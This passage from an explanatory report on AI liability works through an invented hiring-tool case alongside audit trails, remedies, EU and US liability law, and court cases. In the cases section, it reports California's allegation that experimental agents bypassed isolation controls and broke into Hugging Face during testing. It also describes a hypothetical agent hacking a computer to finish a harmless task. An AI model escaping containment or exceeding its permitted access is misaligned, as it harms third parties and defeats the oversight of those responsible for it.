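The update made almost no difference with the original prompt. It mainly weakened the effect of the firm's instruction, which used to raise the ratio by 0.12 and now raises it by only 0.05. A developer that tested the new version with a plain prompt would have seen nothing wrong. If the ratio with the original prompt had fallen to 0.62, the model itself would have become worse, and the developer's own tests could have revealed it.

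This comparison requires the old version. If the developer has withdrawn it, the firm has to rely on saved test results, which are useful only if the firm recorded the exact prompt, settings and model version.

### What an audit trail must record

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a dated, tamper-evident record that links technical changes to the people who approved them. In one invented example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version and prompt were live that day and who had approved them. This information is often scattered across a company's configuration files, engineering tools and emails.

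The table adapts their stages to the hiring tool.

| Stage | What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Name, version, supplier, licence limits, person responsible | "Uses the developer's current model; no fixed version" |
| Adapting it | Versions of prompts, data and filters; test results and known limits | "Fairness instruction added; ratio 0.82" |
| Deploying it | What went live and when, settings, who approved it, who can reverse it | "Live for all employers; approved by head of product" |
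| Running it | Use, regular checks, incidents and the response to each | "Monthly test: ratio 0.74; ranking stopped" |

Ojewale and colleagues also want the trail to have separate entries for approvals and exceptions. Somebody at the hiring firm decided that a monthly test was enough, and the trail should record that person's name and reason.

To make tampering visible, each entry can carry a fingerprint calculated from its own content and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

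*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *e*ᵢ is the entry and *H* is a function that turns any text into a short code. If someone edits an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the chain. This does not stop a company that holds the whole log from rewriting it and recalculating every code, or from deleting the most recent entries. Ojewale and colleagues mention digital signatures and outside time-stamping as stronger protection. A cheap version would be for the firm to email its latest code to an outside auditor every day.

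Companies are unlikely to show one another their full logs. The developer could instead publish a signed reference to an entry in its log, along with a few harmless details such as the model's version number. For the hiring tool, a signed and dated notice that one version had replaced another would establish when the model changed without revealing anything about the weights.

An audit trail shows the order of events but not what caused them. The ratio might have fallen after the update for some other reason, so the firm still has to rerun its pairs. Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library to show that audit trails are practical, but they illustrated the benefits with invented cases and did not test whether the trails help real investigators.

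### Four aims of a remedy

In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) distinguish four responses to harm. *Recourse* stops the harm, *repair* tries to return the injured party to their earlier position, *reparation* compensates them, and *prevention* keeps the harm from occurring.

The hiring firm achieves recourse by dropping the new version of the model. For repair, it can ask employers to reconsider everyone the old version would have shortlisted. Suppose 130 of these 210 people applied for jobs that are still open. The jobs the other 80 applied for have closed, so those applicants can only receive reparation. Dated versions and weekly tests would help prevent similar harm.

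Some of the 210 probably lost their places for reasons unrelated to their group, because any update reshuffles borderline candidates. The firm can't easily tell which ones, so it makes sense to reconsider them all, as well as any group A applicants who lost places. The 90 who gained places did nothing wrong and should keep their interviews.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues say a remedy must be achievable, and the parties it depends on must agree to it or have no choice. In this case, repair is achievable only if the old version still exists, and it needs the employers' cooperation.

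Their main example is an invented hospital system. A company updates its speech-to-text software, which improves overall but gets worse at recognizing a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. Another company's model uses the doctors' transcribed notes to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and starts to underestimate the risk. The hospital can switch to a competitor's sepsis model, but this may not help if that model relies on the same notes. The speech company may not know it has caused harm.

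Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues argue that a single company running every component could trace and repair a fault more easily, but hospitals and patients would have less power to make the company fix it. In a market of independent companies, customers can switch suppliers more easily but may not know which component to replace. The argument is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often either problem occurs.

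### The EU's new product liability rules

A patient harmed in this way in the EU may soon have a stronger claim. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Four features matter for AI:

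- Software is a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a commercial activity.
- The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A component can be software, such as a general-purpose model.
- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect.
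- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or its causal role is likely can also benefit from a presumption, which the company may rebut.

*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that under Article 7(2), courts judge defectiveness partly by a product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that come from updates under its control.

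These rules let an injured person claim against the developer and the practitioner together, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes that person. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the practitioner's product or from the practitioner's instructions, so the two companies are likely to argue over whether the fault was in the model or in what the practitioner built around it. A test like the hiring firm's four runs would be useful evidence.

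The directive does little for rejected job applicants. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. It does not cover the loss of an interview, so an applicant would normally have to rely on discrimination law.

Claims also depend on national law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own laws, and they can differ on some points, such as whether a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for hidden faults in AI models. If a state misses the deadline, a claimant generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret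 existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

### Proposals for new liability rules

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped applicants more by making fault-based claims easier to prove. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as one example. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

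The European Parliament debated the subject on 22 October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act gives companies duties before harm occurs, which is different from giving injured people a right to compensation. The split does not follow party lines exactly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the policy researcher Risto Uuk lists Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right, among those who see gaps in the law.

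The Trump administration has turned to liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks favour existing liability law. On 9 October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. But Eastland notes that few precedents exist for dividing responsibility between the company that designs a model and those who deploy it.

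In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), law professor Gabriel Weil says an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main US hacking law, for example, requires proof of intent. If a user gives an agent a harmless task and it breaks into a computer to complete it, it may be that neither the user nor the developer intended the break-in, and the agent can't be sued because it is not a legal person.

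Two proposals in Congress would hold developers to different standards. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so a developer could defend itself by showing that its precautions were reasonable. Representative Lori Trahan's draft, the CLAIM Act, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the draft aims to make it easier for third parties to sue.

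Trahan's approach would close Weil's gap more completely, because a victim would not need to prove intent or negligence. It could also make a careful developer pay for a practitioner's mistake, unless the final text lets the developer recover the money. *Law at the Speed of AI* raises the concern that strict liability for companies that deploy agents would discourage their use unless companies can manage and insure the risk. This argument is based on incentives and includes no figures on what insurers charge or cover. The hiring firm should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers discrimination caused by a supplier's model.

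The gap Weil describes is smaller in hiring than in hacking, because US discrimination law can cover unintentional discrimination. The Hawley–Murphy bill would not help job applicants, since it concerns hacking.

### What courts have decided so far

An allegation is one side's account. A settlement usually ends a case without deciding who was right, while a judgment is a court's decision, which may be provisional. None of the four cases below has settled, and only the German one has led to a judgment on liability.

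| Case | Who controlled what | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher against Google, Munich | Google controlled the model and the search product | Judgment in interim proceedings, May 2026; not final when Google announced an appeal |
| California against OpenAI | OpenAI controlled the models and the test environment | Allegations, filed November 2026 |
| *Harper v. Sirius XM* | iCIMS made the hiring tool; Sirius XM used it | Allegations, still pending in August 2026 |
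| *Mobley v. Workday* | Workday made and ran the screening tools; employers used them | Allegations that a judge has allowed to proceed |

Google's AI Overviews answer search queries with generated summaries. One wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026). The Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) held Google directly liable because the summaries are Google's own content, so the legal protections for search engines and hosting services do not apply. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons: the summaries use their own words, they contained claims found in no source, and treating them as search results would leave victims without a remedy. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation of the court's order. *German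 court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* reported in June that Google said it would appeal.

The court did not have to divide responsibility between two companies, because Google had both knowledge and control. Its reasoning might still apply to a practitioner that publishes a rented model's output as its own. The law firm SKW Schwarz points out that a second German decision took a different approach, so it is too early to treat the ruling as a general rule.

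Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as it would treat human staff. Schneier cites a 2024 Canadian decision against Air Canada, whose chatbot had promised a customer a discount. The airline unsuccessfully argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Schneier's rule is fair to the customer, who dealt only with the airline, but it doesn't settle how much an airline should be able to recover from the company that supplied a faulty model.

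In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a cybersecurity test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. California and OpenAI dispute whether the company broke the law. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards, according to Boone's *California sues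 OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, 27 of which the company had disclosed. It wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though it could count violations differently. Court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models and to surrender profits could cost the company much more. No practitioner was involved, so OpenAI can't argue that a customer misused its model.

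Florida's separate suit over ChatGPT, filed in June, includes negligence and strict liability claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A court may therefore have to consider liability without fault before Congress votes on it.

The radio company Sirius XM rejected nearly all of Arshon Harper's roughly 150 job applications. Harper alleges that the company's screening tool, made by iCIMS, disproportionately rejected African American applicants. *Artificial Intelligence Bias* describes the suit as a class action that claims both intentional and unintentional discrimination. Sirius XM has asked the judge to rule for it on the written claims alone. Harper's reply in February 2026 attached iCIMS's guides to its software, according to the court record at PacerMonitor. Applicants have little other evidence of how a tool works before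 a court orders disclosure. The case was still pending in August, according to Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026).

Workday sells software that other companies use to screen applicants, so it is closer to the hiring firm in the invented case, while Sirius XM is in the employer's position. In 2024, a federal judge let a claim proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The judge reasoned that an employer cannot escape liability by delegating hiring and that its agent can be liable too, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* says the ruling relied heavily on how much of the decision employers had handed over to the tool.

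On 22 June 2026, the judge also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software used signs such as gaps in employment to screen out people with disabilities. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday denies the claims and says its tools do not make hiring decisions. The judge has decided only that the case can continue.

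If the agent theory succeeds, a vendor whose tool rejects people automatically will be more exposed to liability than one whose tool only sorts applications for a human to read. The theory would be harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, because employers delegate nothing to the developer and may not know which model the tool uses.

### Dividing the bill for the hiring tool

Suppose that the 80 applicants who sought jobs that are no longer open receive $6,000 each, or $480,000 in total, and that 20 of them applied in each of the four weeks. The developer offered no dated versions of its model, so the firm could not refuse the update. The total excludes people who lost places because of the older gap of 5.4 points, which the firm knew about when it sold the tool.

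| Rule | Developer | Firm | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | $480,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Knowledge of the use | $120,000 | $360,000 | $0 |

Under the control rule, the developer pays everything because it replaced the model and the firm had no way to keep the old one. If the developer had offered dated versions, the firm would have controlled whether the update reached its tool, and it would pay much of the bill.

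Under the knowledge rule, the developer pays for the first week, when it knew the model had changed and the firm had no reason to suspect a change. The firm pays for the last three weeks, because only the firm could measure the ratio in its own product, and a weekly $28 test would have revealed the drop within a week.

The control rule does not account for how easily the firm could have found the fault, and the knowledge rule does not account for the developer's silence about the update, which contributed to the harm in all four weeks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes weighing each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated user of the AI primarily responsible, but it gives no formula. One reasonable division would charge the developer for the first week's losses and split the losses from the other three weeks equally,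 so that the developer pays $300,000 and the firm $180,000.

The employers pay nothing under either rule because they did not change the tool and could not see the fault. Applicants may still sue them first, as Harper sued Sirius XM, and the employers would then have to recover the money from the firm.

The firm may also be unable to collect the developer's share. If the contract limits the developer's liability to 12 months' fees, the firm can recover only $7,000 of the $300,000. The applicants never agreed to that limit and could try to sue the developer directly, but the firm may have promised to cover such claims. Unless a court sets those terms aside, the firm would bear at least $473,000 under either rule. If it can't pay, the applicants will probably have to seek compensation from the employers.
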